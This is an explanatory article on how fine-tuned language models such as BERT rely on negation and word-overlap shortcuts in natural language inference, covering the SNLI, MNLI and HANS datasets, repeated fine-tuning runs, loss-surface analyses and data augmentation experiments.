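# Negation and word overlap in fine-tuned language models, and when zero-shot transfer to behavioural tests is a fair test

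## Language inference, fine-tuning and two kinds of test

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one sentence, the premise, entails a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open. Researchers have long used the task to measure language understanding, since misreading a single word can change the answer. In the late 2010s, language models (neural networks that learn by predicting words in large bodies of text) began to score about as well as human annotators on the standard NLI datasets. Over the same years, other researchers wrote small tests in which the answer depended on a "not", or in which two sentences shared their words but differed in meaning. The same models often failed these tests. How to interpret these failures depends on how the models learned the task.

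### The task and its two large datasets

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) explained the three labels in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* with the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field." If the caption is true, "There are animals outdoors" must be true as well, so the label is entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might or might not be true, so it is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because the dogs cannot run and sit at once.

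The explanation was part of the instructions for building the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). About 2,500 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs, saw captions from the photo site Flickr without the photos. For each caption they wrote three new ones, called hypotheses: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. This produced 570,152 sentence pairs, roughly a hundred times as many as any earlier resource of its kind. The workers therefore knew the label of each hypothesis before they wrote it.

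For about a tenth of the pairs, four more people supplied labels. At least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of cases, and all five in 58%. Labelling is difficult partly because it rests on a convention. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. Bowman and colleagues dealt with this by having both sentences describe one scene, so a contradiction in SNLI is roughly a sentence that cannot be true of the same picture. This definition is looser than a logician's, and a model that has learned it will give answers that are marked wrong on a test that uses the strict one.

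Captions are a narrow kind of English. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the procedure with premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government reports and fiction. Their corpus, known as MultiNLI or MNLI, has 433,000 pairs. The training set and the "matched" test set cover the same five genres, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five. Negation occurs in 31% of the development pairs, against 5% in SNLI.

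### Pre-training and fine-tuning

BERT, a model from Google, set the pattern for the experiments of the following years. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the model in two stages. The first, pre-training, needs no labels. The researchers took 3.3 billion words of text from books and Wikipedia, picked 15% of the word pieces at random and blanked most of those. The network adjusts its weights to predict the original word pieces from the words on both sides. It also learns to classify whether one passage followed another in the source, so it is trained on pairs of texts as well.

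Fine-tuning, the second stage, is further training on labelled examples of one task. For NLI, the premise and the hypothesis go in together as one sequence with a special symbol in front. For that symbol the network's last layer produces a vector *C* of *H* numbers (768 in the smaller version of BERT). A new layer of weights *W*, with one row for each of the three labels, turns the vector into probabilities:

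*p* = softmax(*C W*ᵀ)

Softmax rescales the three scores so that they are positive and sum to one. Training then adjusts the weights to make the correct label more probable. The new layer has 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights and the pre-trained network has about 110 million, and fine-tuning adjusts all of them. After three passes over the MNLI training set, the smaller BERT reached 84.6% on the matched test and a version three times its size reached 86.7%, both higher than any previous result.

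In this procedure, the network receives pairs and labels but no definition of entailment. It can reduce its error by learning any regularity that predicts the labels. A regularity that works on most training examples but differs from the rule the dataset's makers intended is a shortcut.

### The clues in the hypotheses

Someone paid little to write false captions quickly can simply add "not" to a true one. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) measured how often such habits made the correct label predictable. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only the words and word pairs in a text, on the hypotheses without the premises. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to do the task, since nobody can tell whether "The man is sleeping" follows from a sentence they have not seen. The classifier still got 67%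 of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI right, compared with about 35% for the majority baseline, which always gives the most common label.

| Test set | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only | DIIN, all pairs | DIIN, "hard" pairs | DIIN, "easy" pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 86.5% | 72.7% | 93.4% |
| MNLI matched | 35.4% | 53.9% | 77.0% | 64.1% | 87.6% |
| MNLI mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% | 76.5% | 64.4% | 86.8% |

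To find the clues, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information of each word *w* and label *l*, log [*p*(*w*, *l*) / (*p*(*w*) *p*(*l*))]. It is zero when word and label are independent and grows as they occur together more often than independence would predict. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. So was "sleeping", which is incompatible with almost anything else a person in a photo might be doing. Some clues plausibly come from the instructions, whose example about the dogs contains "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick". Generic words became typical of entailment, and purpose clauses became typical of neutral. No single word explains the classifier's success, though. Of the five words most typical of contradiction in MNLI, even the most common appears in only 7.6% of the contradicting hypotheses.

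Word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis is another clue. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with only 0.2% of the others. This difference rewards the overlap shortcut of answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of check on ten datasets at about the same time. Their hypothesis-only model beat the majority baseline on six, with 69.0% on SNLI. On one of the six it scored 86.6%, while the best published system, which used both sentences, scored 80.6%. Later analyses also find the negation clue. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every hypothesis containing "nobody is" in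 its data was labelled contradiction.

A clue in the data does not prove that full models rely on it. Gururangan and colleagues called a pair "easy" if the hypothesis-only classifier had got it right and "hard" if it had not, then tested three models that read both sentences (right-hand columns of the table). DIIN, the best of the three, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. The drop points that way, but hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons. DIIN was evidently doing more than using the clues, since a model that simply copied the classifier's choices would have scored zero on the hard pairs, but the split does not show how much more.

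### In-distribution tests and behavioural tests

All the scores so far come from in-distribution tests, which use unseen examples made in the same way as the training examples. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, explained why these tests cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule. If researchers split one dataset at random, any correlation in the training part will hold approximately in the test part, so a model that has learned the correlation scores well on both. For example, "The man is awake" entails "The man is not sleeping". A model that predicts contradiction whenever "not" appears gets this pair wrong but loses little accuracy overall, because crowd workers seldom wrote such pairs.

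The shortcut may even raise a model's score. Williams and colleagues found that 48% of the MNLI development pairs with a negation were contradictions, against about a third of all pairs, and that their early models did slightly better on the pairs with a negation (75% against 72% for the strongest model). They suspected that the models were using negation to predict the label. Testing on new genres also seems to be a weak safeguard, because the hypothesis-only classifier lost less than two points between the matched test and the mismatched one, where the topics were different but the hypotheses were written in the same way.

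A behavioural test, also called a challenge set, checks for one ability with inputs that a model lacking that ability should get wrong. The test uses only the model's answers. For negation, the inputs are pairs with an important negation, which *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022) defines as one whose removal would change the correct answer. For word overlap, they are pairs like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". Such examples are deliberately outside the training distribution, and *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) calls success on them out-of-distribution generalisation.

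Linzen wanted expert-made tests of this sort to supplement or replace the in-distribution ones. He argued against fine-tuning models on the expert-made tests, because any benchmark may contain accidental regularities that a model could learn. But his diagnosis, that models are "unable to discern the intentions of the data set's designers", can also serve as a defence of them. If the training pairs fit both the shortcut and the intended rule, learning the shortcut is not obviously an error of reasoning. A person would choose the intended rule, but people come to the task already knowing what "not" does and what the experimenter probably wants.

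### Two senses of "zero-shot"

Researchers often call a result on a behavioural test "zero-shot", which can mean at least two things. In zero-shot transfer, they fine-tune a model on one dataset, such as MNLI, then evaluate it on a behavioural test without training it on any examples from that test. In zero-shot prompting, they describe the task to the model in words, without giving it worked examples or fine-tuning it for that task.

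Papers use "zero-shot" in different ways. *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (2024) reserves "zero-shot transfer" for the fine-tuned case, as above. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, notes that others had used the same phrase for prompting, sometimes with worked examples in the prompt, and avoids it as ambiguous. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) describes a case between these two, in which a model is fine-tuned on many tasks and then tested on tasks absent from the training.

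The fairness of a transfer test depends on whether the training data gave the model enough information to determine the right answer. Training on hundreds of thousands of pairs in which "not" usually signals contradiction misleads the model. Prompting avoids this problem, and Brown and colleagues count the avoidance of such spurious correlations among its advantages, but the prompt may not make the task clear. They concede that the setting is sometimes "unfairly hard", because a person asked for a table of world records in the 200 metres might reasonably wonder what to put in it.

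In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models on five natural language inference (NLI) benchmarks. These were base models, which had been pre-trained but not yet trained to follow instructions. With no worked example in the prompt, they did poorly on four of the five benchmarks. One example raised their accuracy markedly, and going beyond three or four added little. A single example can hardly teach a model what entailment is, so much of the initial failure probably came from prompts that didn't make clear what the labels meant or what form the answer should take.

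It is also harder to verify that a test is zero-shot for a prompted model, because the model's pre-training text may include the test. Madaan and colleagues searched the training text of two models they had trained themselves for sequences of eight word pieces that also appeared in the benchmarks, and found virtually no inflation of the scores.

### Chance, the majority baseline and scores far below them

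A model that guesses evenly among *k* labels scores 1/*k* on average, so the chance level is 33.3% with three labels and 50% with two. The majority baseline, which is the score from always giving the most common label, can be far higher. It is 85.3% on one of the two-label datasets that Poliak and colleagues examined, and their hypothesis-only model got the same score. When a hypothesis-only model does better than the majority baseline, they recommend using its score as the baseline to beat.

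Guessing cannot explain scores far below chance. On 1,000 two-label questions, guessing gives 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, so a score of 10% is 25 standard deviations too low. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested four MNLI-trained models on HANS, a test of word overlap. On the pairs for which the overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, the models scored below 10% in most cases. They were applying a consistent wrong rule. A model that always answered "entailment" would also fail these pairs, but it would do badly on MNLI, where these four did well.

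Overall accuracy can hide a model's bias towards one label. If half the pairs in a test are entailments and a model calls every pair an entailment, it scores 100% on one half, 0% on the other and 50% overall, which looks like guessing. Separate accuracy figures for each correct label are much more informative. F1 scores, which combine how many of a label's cases a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label, can also be misread. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, includes a hypothesis-only check in which two models have F1 scores between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% of random guessing. But a model that always gives the same label gets about 17% when F1 is averaged over three equally common labels, so a low F1 can come from favouring one label, without the model following a systematic wrong rule.

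### Model, data or test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen left open why the models had failed. The architecture might be unable to use word order properly, the MNLI training set might give too weak a signal, or both. To tell these explanations apart, *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) proposes fine-tuning the model briefly on a few examples of the behavioural test. If the failure goes away, the original data probably lacked variety.

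The test can also be at fault. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MNLI answers that were scored as errors for the largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, and found some ambiguity in every one. In one case, 31 out of 100 human annotators agreed with the model. The people who write behavioural tests also make mistakes and follow conventions of their own. So when a model that gets 85% on MNLI fails a test item containing "not", the fault could lie in the model, its training data or the test.

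## The HANS test of word overlap, and one hundred repetitions of it

McCoy and colleagues designed HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) in 2019 to check whether models had learned the overlap shortcut or one of two narrower versions of it. Four models trained on MNLI mostly scored below 10% when the overlap shortcut gave the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues also ran follow-up experiments to find out whether the models, the training data or the test was at fault. A second study then trained one of the models 100 times, and that model's HANS scores varied so much that the original results need a more careful reading.

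### Three nested shortcuts

Each of the three shortcuts is a rule for answering "entailment" from the form of the two sentences alone.

- The overlap shortcut takes no account of word order, so it wrongly treats "The doctor was paid by the actor" as entailing "The doctor paid the actor".
- The subsequence shortcut applies when the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. It goes wrong on "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
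- The constituent shortcut applies when that run is also a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. It goes wrong on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

The rules are nested because every grammatical unit in the premise is an unbroken run of words, and every such run consists of words from the premise. A model that follows the overlap rule gets all three examples wrong, while a model that follows only the constituent rule gets just the last one wrong. The rules also give many correct answers. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and a model can get this pair right without working out who paid whom.

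### Templates, labels and controls

For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. A template is a sentence pattern with slots for nouns, verbs and other words. They generated 1,000 pairs from each of the 30 templates, so HANS has 30,000 pairs, half of them entailments. They made sure the pairs for a broader shortcut did not fit a narrower one.

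HANS has two labels instead of MNLI's three. McCoy and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment" because the line between them was often unclear. For example, if the premise is that a judge helped an actor, "The actor helped the judge" could be neutral, because the actor may also have helped the judge. But most readers would take the premise to suggest that the actor did not, which is close to a contradiction. To score a model, the researchers took the most probable of its three labels, then converted "neutral" or "contradiction" to "non-entailment". Adding the probabilities of those two labels instead, or merging the labels before training, made little difference.

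Merging "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label should have made the non-entailed pairs easier. A model that guesses evenly among the three original labels would get about 67% of those pairs right, because two of the three count as correct.

McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either direction. Otherwise, a model could reject "The book read the student" because books don't read, without using word order. They also restricted the verbs used in pairs like "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" and "The doctor believed the lawyer". To classify this pair correctly, a model needs to have learned that a whole clause can follow "believed", so the researchers used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each of the relevant constructions.

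The verb control ensures that the models have encountered the constructions, but not that MNLI shows which inferences those constructions allow. Later work on fair generalisation tests made this stricter requirement precise.

### Results by correct label

The Decomposable Attention model (DA) ignores word order, ESIM processes the words in sequence, and SPINN combines phrases along a parse tree. BERT was the only one of the four models that had been pre-trained on a large amount of text. McCoy and colleagues trained all four on MNLI without any HANS examples, so testing them on HANS was zero-shot transfer.

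| Model | MNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Half the pairs are entailments, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% overall and 0% on the non-entailed pairs, which are the ones that could expose the shortcut. BERT came close to this, averaging about 97% on the entailed pairs and 12% on the others, or roughly 55% overall. It answered "entailment" for about 93% of all the pairs.

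BERT's few correct rejections came from particular templates. It scored 0% on subject-object swaps, where, for example, "The senators mentioned the artist" does not entail "The artist mentioned the senators". It scored 39% on conjunctions, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists", which does not entail "The presidents saw the tourists".

Much of the 39% may come from a tendency to reject pairs with a conjunction, rather than from a partial grasp of conjunctions. BERT also did unusually badly on the matching template where the hypothesis does follow, as in "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" and "The secretaries saw the actors". It scored only 77% there, which means it answered "non-entailment" for 23% of the conjunctions where that was wrong, compared with 39% of those where it was right.

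### How people do on HANS

Odd sentences or wrong labels could by themselves produce low scores on a test. McCoy and colleagues therefore gave a sample of HANS to 200 people on Mechanical Turk and to three linguists who had not heard of the project. The crowd workers each judged 57 pairs, along with ten very easy ones as an attention check. The researchers excluded the 105 workers who got any of the easy ones wrong. The remaining 95 were right on 76% of the pairs, and the linguists on 97%.

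The linguists' score is good evidence that the labels are sound. The crowd workers' score shows that HANS is hard for ordinary readers, since workers from the same marketplace reach about 92% on MNLI. Some templates resemble sentences that psychologists use because people misread them. For example, after reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some people say that Jerry played the violin. A model's mistake on such an item is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability that people have.

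But the crowd was about equally accurate on the two labels, scoring 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on the others, while BERT scored about 97% and 12%. If BERT failed because the sentences were difficult, one would expect it to make errors on both labels, as the crowd did. The swaps are also among the simplest sentences in the test.

### Too few counterexamples in MNLI

The training set is a likely cause. McCoy and colleagues searched it for pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, and found 2,158 that support the overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. The counterexamples are about one in 1,500 of the 392,702 training pairs, so a model that ignores them all loses almost no training accuracy. The counts are 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence shortcut, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent shortcut.

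Even these counts overstate the evidence against the overlap shortcut. In 133 of the 261 counterexamples, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks. That leaves 128 counterexamples, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency", against 2,158 pairs that support the overlap shortcut, or about one to 17.

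Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, recounted the pairs and found similar numbers, with 2,139 entailments, 69 neutral pairs and 172 contradictions. They also continued training versions of Llama-2-7B, a model about sixty times the size of BERT, on artificial pairs in which every entailment had full overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs of HANS fell towards zero. Artificial data that they had not selected in this way had no consistent effect, although it contained somewhat more overlap than MNLI. Strongly biased data can therefore cause the failure, but a mild increase in bias does not necessarily make it worse.

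The remaining possibility is that the models could not represent the difference between "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". This is certainly true of DA, which has no access to word order, but it is unlikely for BERT. McCoy and colleagues cite Yoav Goldberg's earlier finding that BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires at least telling the subject from the object. They doubt that fine-tuning on a corpus as small as MNLI would have removed this ability. In their view, BERT still had the information, but nothing in MNLI made clear how it bears on entailment.

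They also argue that architecture matters somewhat, because SPINN did better than DA and ESIM on the subsequence and constituent pairs after training on the same data. If so, MNLI must contain some evidence against the shortcuts, and a model with parse trees can use that evidence. But SPINN's advantage is only four to ten percentage points and comes from one run of each model.

### Retraining on examples like those in HANS

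If the training data is at fault, better data should fix the problem. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs to MNLI, made from the same 30 templates as HANS but not included in it, and trained the models again. BERT then scored 100% in all six categories. ESIM came close, but DA still got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right. On MNLI, BERT's accuracy hardly changed, going from 84.1% to 84.4%, while DA's fell from 72.4% to 66.0%.

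This shows that BERT's architecture can make the distinctions in HANS, but not that BERT had learned what entailment is. Thirty templates are few enough to learn one by one, and 30,000 is a large number of training pairs (later experiments used far fewer).

To check for template learning, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments. In each, they left six of the 30 templates out of the added data and tested the models on those six. The results for BERT are easiest to read in pairs, with the non-entailed and entailed versions of each construction side by side.

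| Construction left out of the added data | Not entailed: before → after | Entailed: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase after the subject ("the judge behind the manager") | 25% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Relative clause, overlap pairs | 18% → 84% | 99% → 100% |
| Adverb ("probably" / "certainly") | 8% → 84% | 100% → 96% |
| Clause after a verb ("said" / "remembered") | 22% → 98% | 99% → 43% |
| Clause after "unless" / "because" | 50% → 100% | 100% → 3% |
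| Main clause next to "unless" / "although" | 0% → 17% | 100% → 97% |
| Passive | 0% → 0% | 100% → 0% |

The first three rows show real transfer. With only other templates added to its training data, BERT usually labelled sentences like "Probably the artists saw the authors" as not entailing that the artists saw the authors, and sentences like "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager" as entailing that the lawyers advised the manager.

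The rows for clauses after a verb and after "unless" or "because" show a less useful change. BERT rose to 100% on the pairs with "unless" but fell to 3% on the pairs with "because". It was now answering "non-entailment" almost regardless of the word that introduced the clause. The gain on subject-object swaps calls for the same caution. BERT went from 0% to 100% on them without seeing one in the added data, but in the same experiment it fell from 98% to 20% on pairs like "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager" and "The judges saw the athlete", where the hypothesis does follow.

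The passives are the clearest case. When McCoy and colleagues left out the entailed passives, the added data still contained non-entailed ones, such as the premise "The senators were helped by the managers" with the hypothesis "The senators helped the managers". BERT then scored 0% on the entailed passives, having previously got them all right. It had probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one, answering "non-entailment" whenever the premise was passive. When they left out the non-entailed passives instead, BERT kept labelling these as entailments.

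So a perfect score after retraining on a test's own templates is weak evidence that the model has learned the general rule. Some of the improvement did carry over to a separate set of sentences with comparatives. The retrained BERT rejected 73% of the non-entailed pairs with short sentences, up from 28% before retraining, but only 33% of those with long sentences, up from 26%.

Prompting can have the same problem. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes HANS experiments that put worked examples in a model's prompt without fine-tuning it. The model did clearly better when the examples came from the same distribution as the test pair than when they came only from other subcases.

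### One hundred runs of BERT

All the scores so far come from one trained copy of each model, but fine-tuning involves chance. The new layer that turns BERT's output into labels starts from random weights, and the training pairs come in random order. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only these two things. Every run started from the same pre-trained weights and made three passes over the same data.

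The runs performed almost identically on MNLI. Accuracy on the development set ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label to 93% of the sentence pairs on average. All 100 runs got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs right and the same 526 wrong.

On HANS, by contrast, the accuracy on subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66%.

| Non-entailed pairs | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
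|---|---|---|---|---|
| All overlap pairs | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
| – subject-object swap | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| – phrase after the subject | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| – conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| – passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |
| All subsequence pairs | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
| All constituent pairs | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |

The BERT model in the original HANS experiment was thus a rather poor example, with 0% accuracy on swaps and 16% on the non-entailed overlap pairs as a whole. Even so, the best of the 100 runs was only slightly above chance on these pairs. How badly BERT fails varies between runs on some templates, but it fails on others in every run, and no run got more than 4% of the non-entailed passives right.

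Some of the variation comes from the way HANS is built. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained several models ten times each and split the variance of the accuracy into two parts. Let *Cᵢ* be 1 if a run gets pair *i* right and 0 if not. For a test of *N* pairs,

Var(accuracy) = (1/*N*²) Σ Var(*Cᵢ*) + (2/*N*²) Σ Cov(*Cᵢ*, *Cⱼ*),

where the second sum covers every two different pairs *i* and *j*. The first term measures how much the answers to single pairs fluctuate by themselves. The second measures how far the answers change together. For BERT on MNLI, the square roots of the two terms were 0.18 and 0.16 percentage points. On HANS they were 0.10 and 1.51. Almost all the instability on HANS therefore comes from groups of pairs that flip together, and a plot of the correlations shows that the groups coincide with the templates.

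A thousand pairs from one template are thus much like one question asked a thousand times. They measure very precisely how a given run handles that template, but give little information about other sentences. On a more varied test, scores should differ less between runs. *ConjNLI* (2020), a test of sentences with conjunctions, reports a standard deviation of only 0.59 points over ten runs of RoBERTa, a model with BERT's architecture and longer pre-training.

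Overall accuracy greatly understates the instability. The non-entailed overlap pairs make up a sixth of HANS, so a swing from 5% to 55% on them changes the overall score by only about eight points. Zhou and colleagues saw a gap of about four points between their best and worst runs on the whole test. They also used a large part of HANS to choose the best stopping point for each BERT run. This raised the average from 61.6% to 64.3% but left the spread almost unchanged, so a poor choice of stopping point does not explain the differences between runs.

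Recent repetitions gave similar results. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that ordinarily fine-tuned BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% (±9.8 points) on the non-entailed overlap pairs. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports the same MNLI score after ordinary fine-tuning, and 20.0% on all non-entailed HANS pairs.

### Two regions of the loss surface

McCoy and colleagues suggested that training can end at many points that fit MNLI equally well, so small chance differences determine which one a run reaches. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) examined the same 100 models in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* and found support for this idea.

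They treated all the weights of a model as the coordinates of a point, θ, and the model's error on MNLI, the loss *L*, as the height of a landscape at that point. For two models they computed the loss along the straight line between them,

*L*(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂), for α from 0 to 1.

If the loss stays low along the whole line between two models, they lie in the same basin. If it rises above the weighted average of the losses at the two ends, a barrier separates the models. Juneja and colleagues measured the largest barrier on any stretch of each line and used these measurements, not HANS, to group the models.

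The models fell into two groups. The 12 models in the smaller group averaged 9.6% on the non-entailed overlap pairs, and the larger group averaged 30.1%. Their MNLI averages were 83.9% and 84.4%, respectively. Scores on the overlap pairs still varied within the larger group, with a standard deviation of 11 points, so the grouping accounts for only part of the spread.

Juneja and colleagues call the better models "generalizing", which is too strong a word for an average of 30%. Models that did well on the non-entailed constituent pairs tended to belong to the smaller group, which did badly on overlap. A plausible explanation is that the smaller group treats a sentence more like an unordered set of words, while the larger group has learned to detect grammatical structure but uses it for a different shortcut. If so, neither group has learned the intended rule.

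The basins are separate only along straight lines, since the researchers could connect good and bad models by curved paths along which the loss on MNLI stays nearly constant. The groups also differ slightly on MNLI, and the researchers used the same MNLI pairs to form the groups and to compare their accuracy. RoBERTa models did not form clear groups and scored significantly better on the overlap pairs, which suggests that more pre-training makes the outcome depend less on luck.

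An experiment on the models' layers supports the earlier argument that BERT has the grammatical information but may fail to use it. For *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 models on the overlap pairs. They joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another and measured accuracy on MNLI. Joining a good model to a bad one barely lowered accuracy when the switch came early, and the drop became significant only when more than about three quarters of the layers came from the first model. The good and bad models therefore seem to compute much the same features of a sentence and to differ only near the end, where the model turns those features into a label. This evidence is indirect, since the experiment did not test for subjects and objects.

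### Larger models and prompted models

BERT is small by later standards, and model size affects performance on HANS. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned seven OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, on as few as 16 examples and tested them on the overlap part of HANS. The smallest models did poorly, and more training data improved their in-distribution scores but not their HANS scores. Most runs of the three largest models did about as well on HANS as on MNLI, or better.

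That last result depends on Mosbach and colleagues having picked the best checkpoint from each training run by its score on HANS, a choice for which 50 HANS examples were enough. When they picked it by the score on in-distribution examples instead, only the largest models did well. Choosing by HANS score uses information that strict zero-shot transfer excludes.

Larger models can have this problem too. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a LLaMA and a Qwen model fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI got 39.2% and 45.1% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right. Both scores are well above BERT's usual range but below chance.

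*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found very large differences between prompted models. With no worked examples, OpenAI's GPT-4 got 100% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right, 73.5% of the subsequence pairs and 80.0% of the constituent pairs, and at least 95% of the entailed pairs of each kind. The 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 scored 42.2%, 6.0% and 0.8% on the non-entailed pairs, close to BERT's pattern on the last two. A model can therefore make these errors without being fine-tuned on MNLI for the test.

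Worked examples could even cause the errors. When Yuan and colleagues added three random MNLI pairs to the prompt of the 70-billion-parameter version, its scores on the non-entailed pairs fell from 35–54% to below 4%, while its scores on the entailed pairs rose to nearly 100%. Three pairs are too few to have taught the model much about English, so they more likely changed which label it favoured.

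### How much one run can show

One run can prove that a result is possible. The original BERT run showed that a model can score 84% on MNLI and fail every subject-object swap, and better runs do not refute that. Similarly, the run that scored 66% on swaps showed that BERT can be trained on MNLI without failing nearly all of them.

A single score is a very rough estimate of BERT's average on the swaps, because the standard deviation across runs is 17 points. The average of ten runs would have a standard error of 17/√10, or about 5 points. If two architectures both varied this much and each was run ten times, their averages would have to differ by around 15 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

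The repeated runs support some of the original experiment's comparisons better than others. BERT beat DA and ESIM on the non-entailed overlap pairs, where even the worst of the 100 BERT runs scored 5% and DA and ESIM scored 1%. SPINN beat BERT by 6% to 4% on the subsequence pairs, but BERT's own scores there range from 1% to 14%, so this lead is not good evidence that SPINN is better. Testing the argument that parse trees helped SPINN resist the shortcuts would require repeated runs of SPINN, DA and ESIM as well.

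All 100 runs started from the same pre-trained weights, so the results apply only to fine-tuning that particular BERT on MNLI in the standard way. McCoy and colleagues expect that the results would vary even more if the pre-training were repeated too. A claim about the architecture would need evidence from repeated pre-training and from other training data.

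## How many counterexamples it takes to unlearn the overlap shortcut

McCoy and colleagues fixed BERT's failure on HANS by adding 30,000 pairs made from the test's own templates to its training data. If they were right that BERT already had the grammatical information, a few hundred pairs might have been enough. Otherwise, BERT would have had to learn the grammar of each construction from the added pairs.

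### Missing grammar or a missing link to inference

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) calls these possibilities the missed connection hypothesis and the representational inadequacy hypothesis. If only the connection is missing, a small number of pairs from one construction should also improve BERT's answers on other constructions. If the grammar is missing, BERT should need many more pairs, and learning one construction should help little with others. Each hypothesis could be true of some constructions.

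To make new pairs, the researchers searched MNLI for sentences with a simple subject and object, then swapped them. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". In the version that worked best, the original sentence was the premise, the inverted one was the hypothesis, and the label was always non-entailment. Because a program did all this, some sentences were odd ("A lot of noise made the carriage") and some labels were doubtful. For example, if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer too.

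Min and colleagues added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT 15 times with each amount. The 405 pairs are about 0.1% of the training set. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. The table gives average accuracy on HANS, with the 100 earlier runs as the baseline. The third column shows whether the hypothesis reorders the premise's words, judging by Min and colleagues' example of each construction.

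| HANS pairs | Correct label | Order changes? | None added | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | Not entailed | Yes | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Phrase after the subject | Not entailed | Yes | 41% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Relative clause | Not entailed | Yes | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| Conjunction | Not entailed | Yes | 45% | 59% | 69% | 81% |
| Passive | Not entailed | No | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
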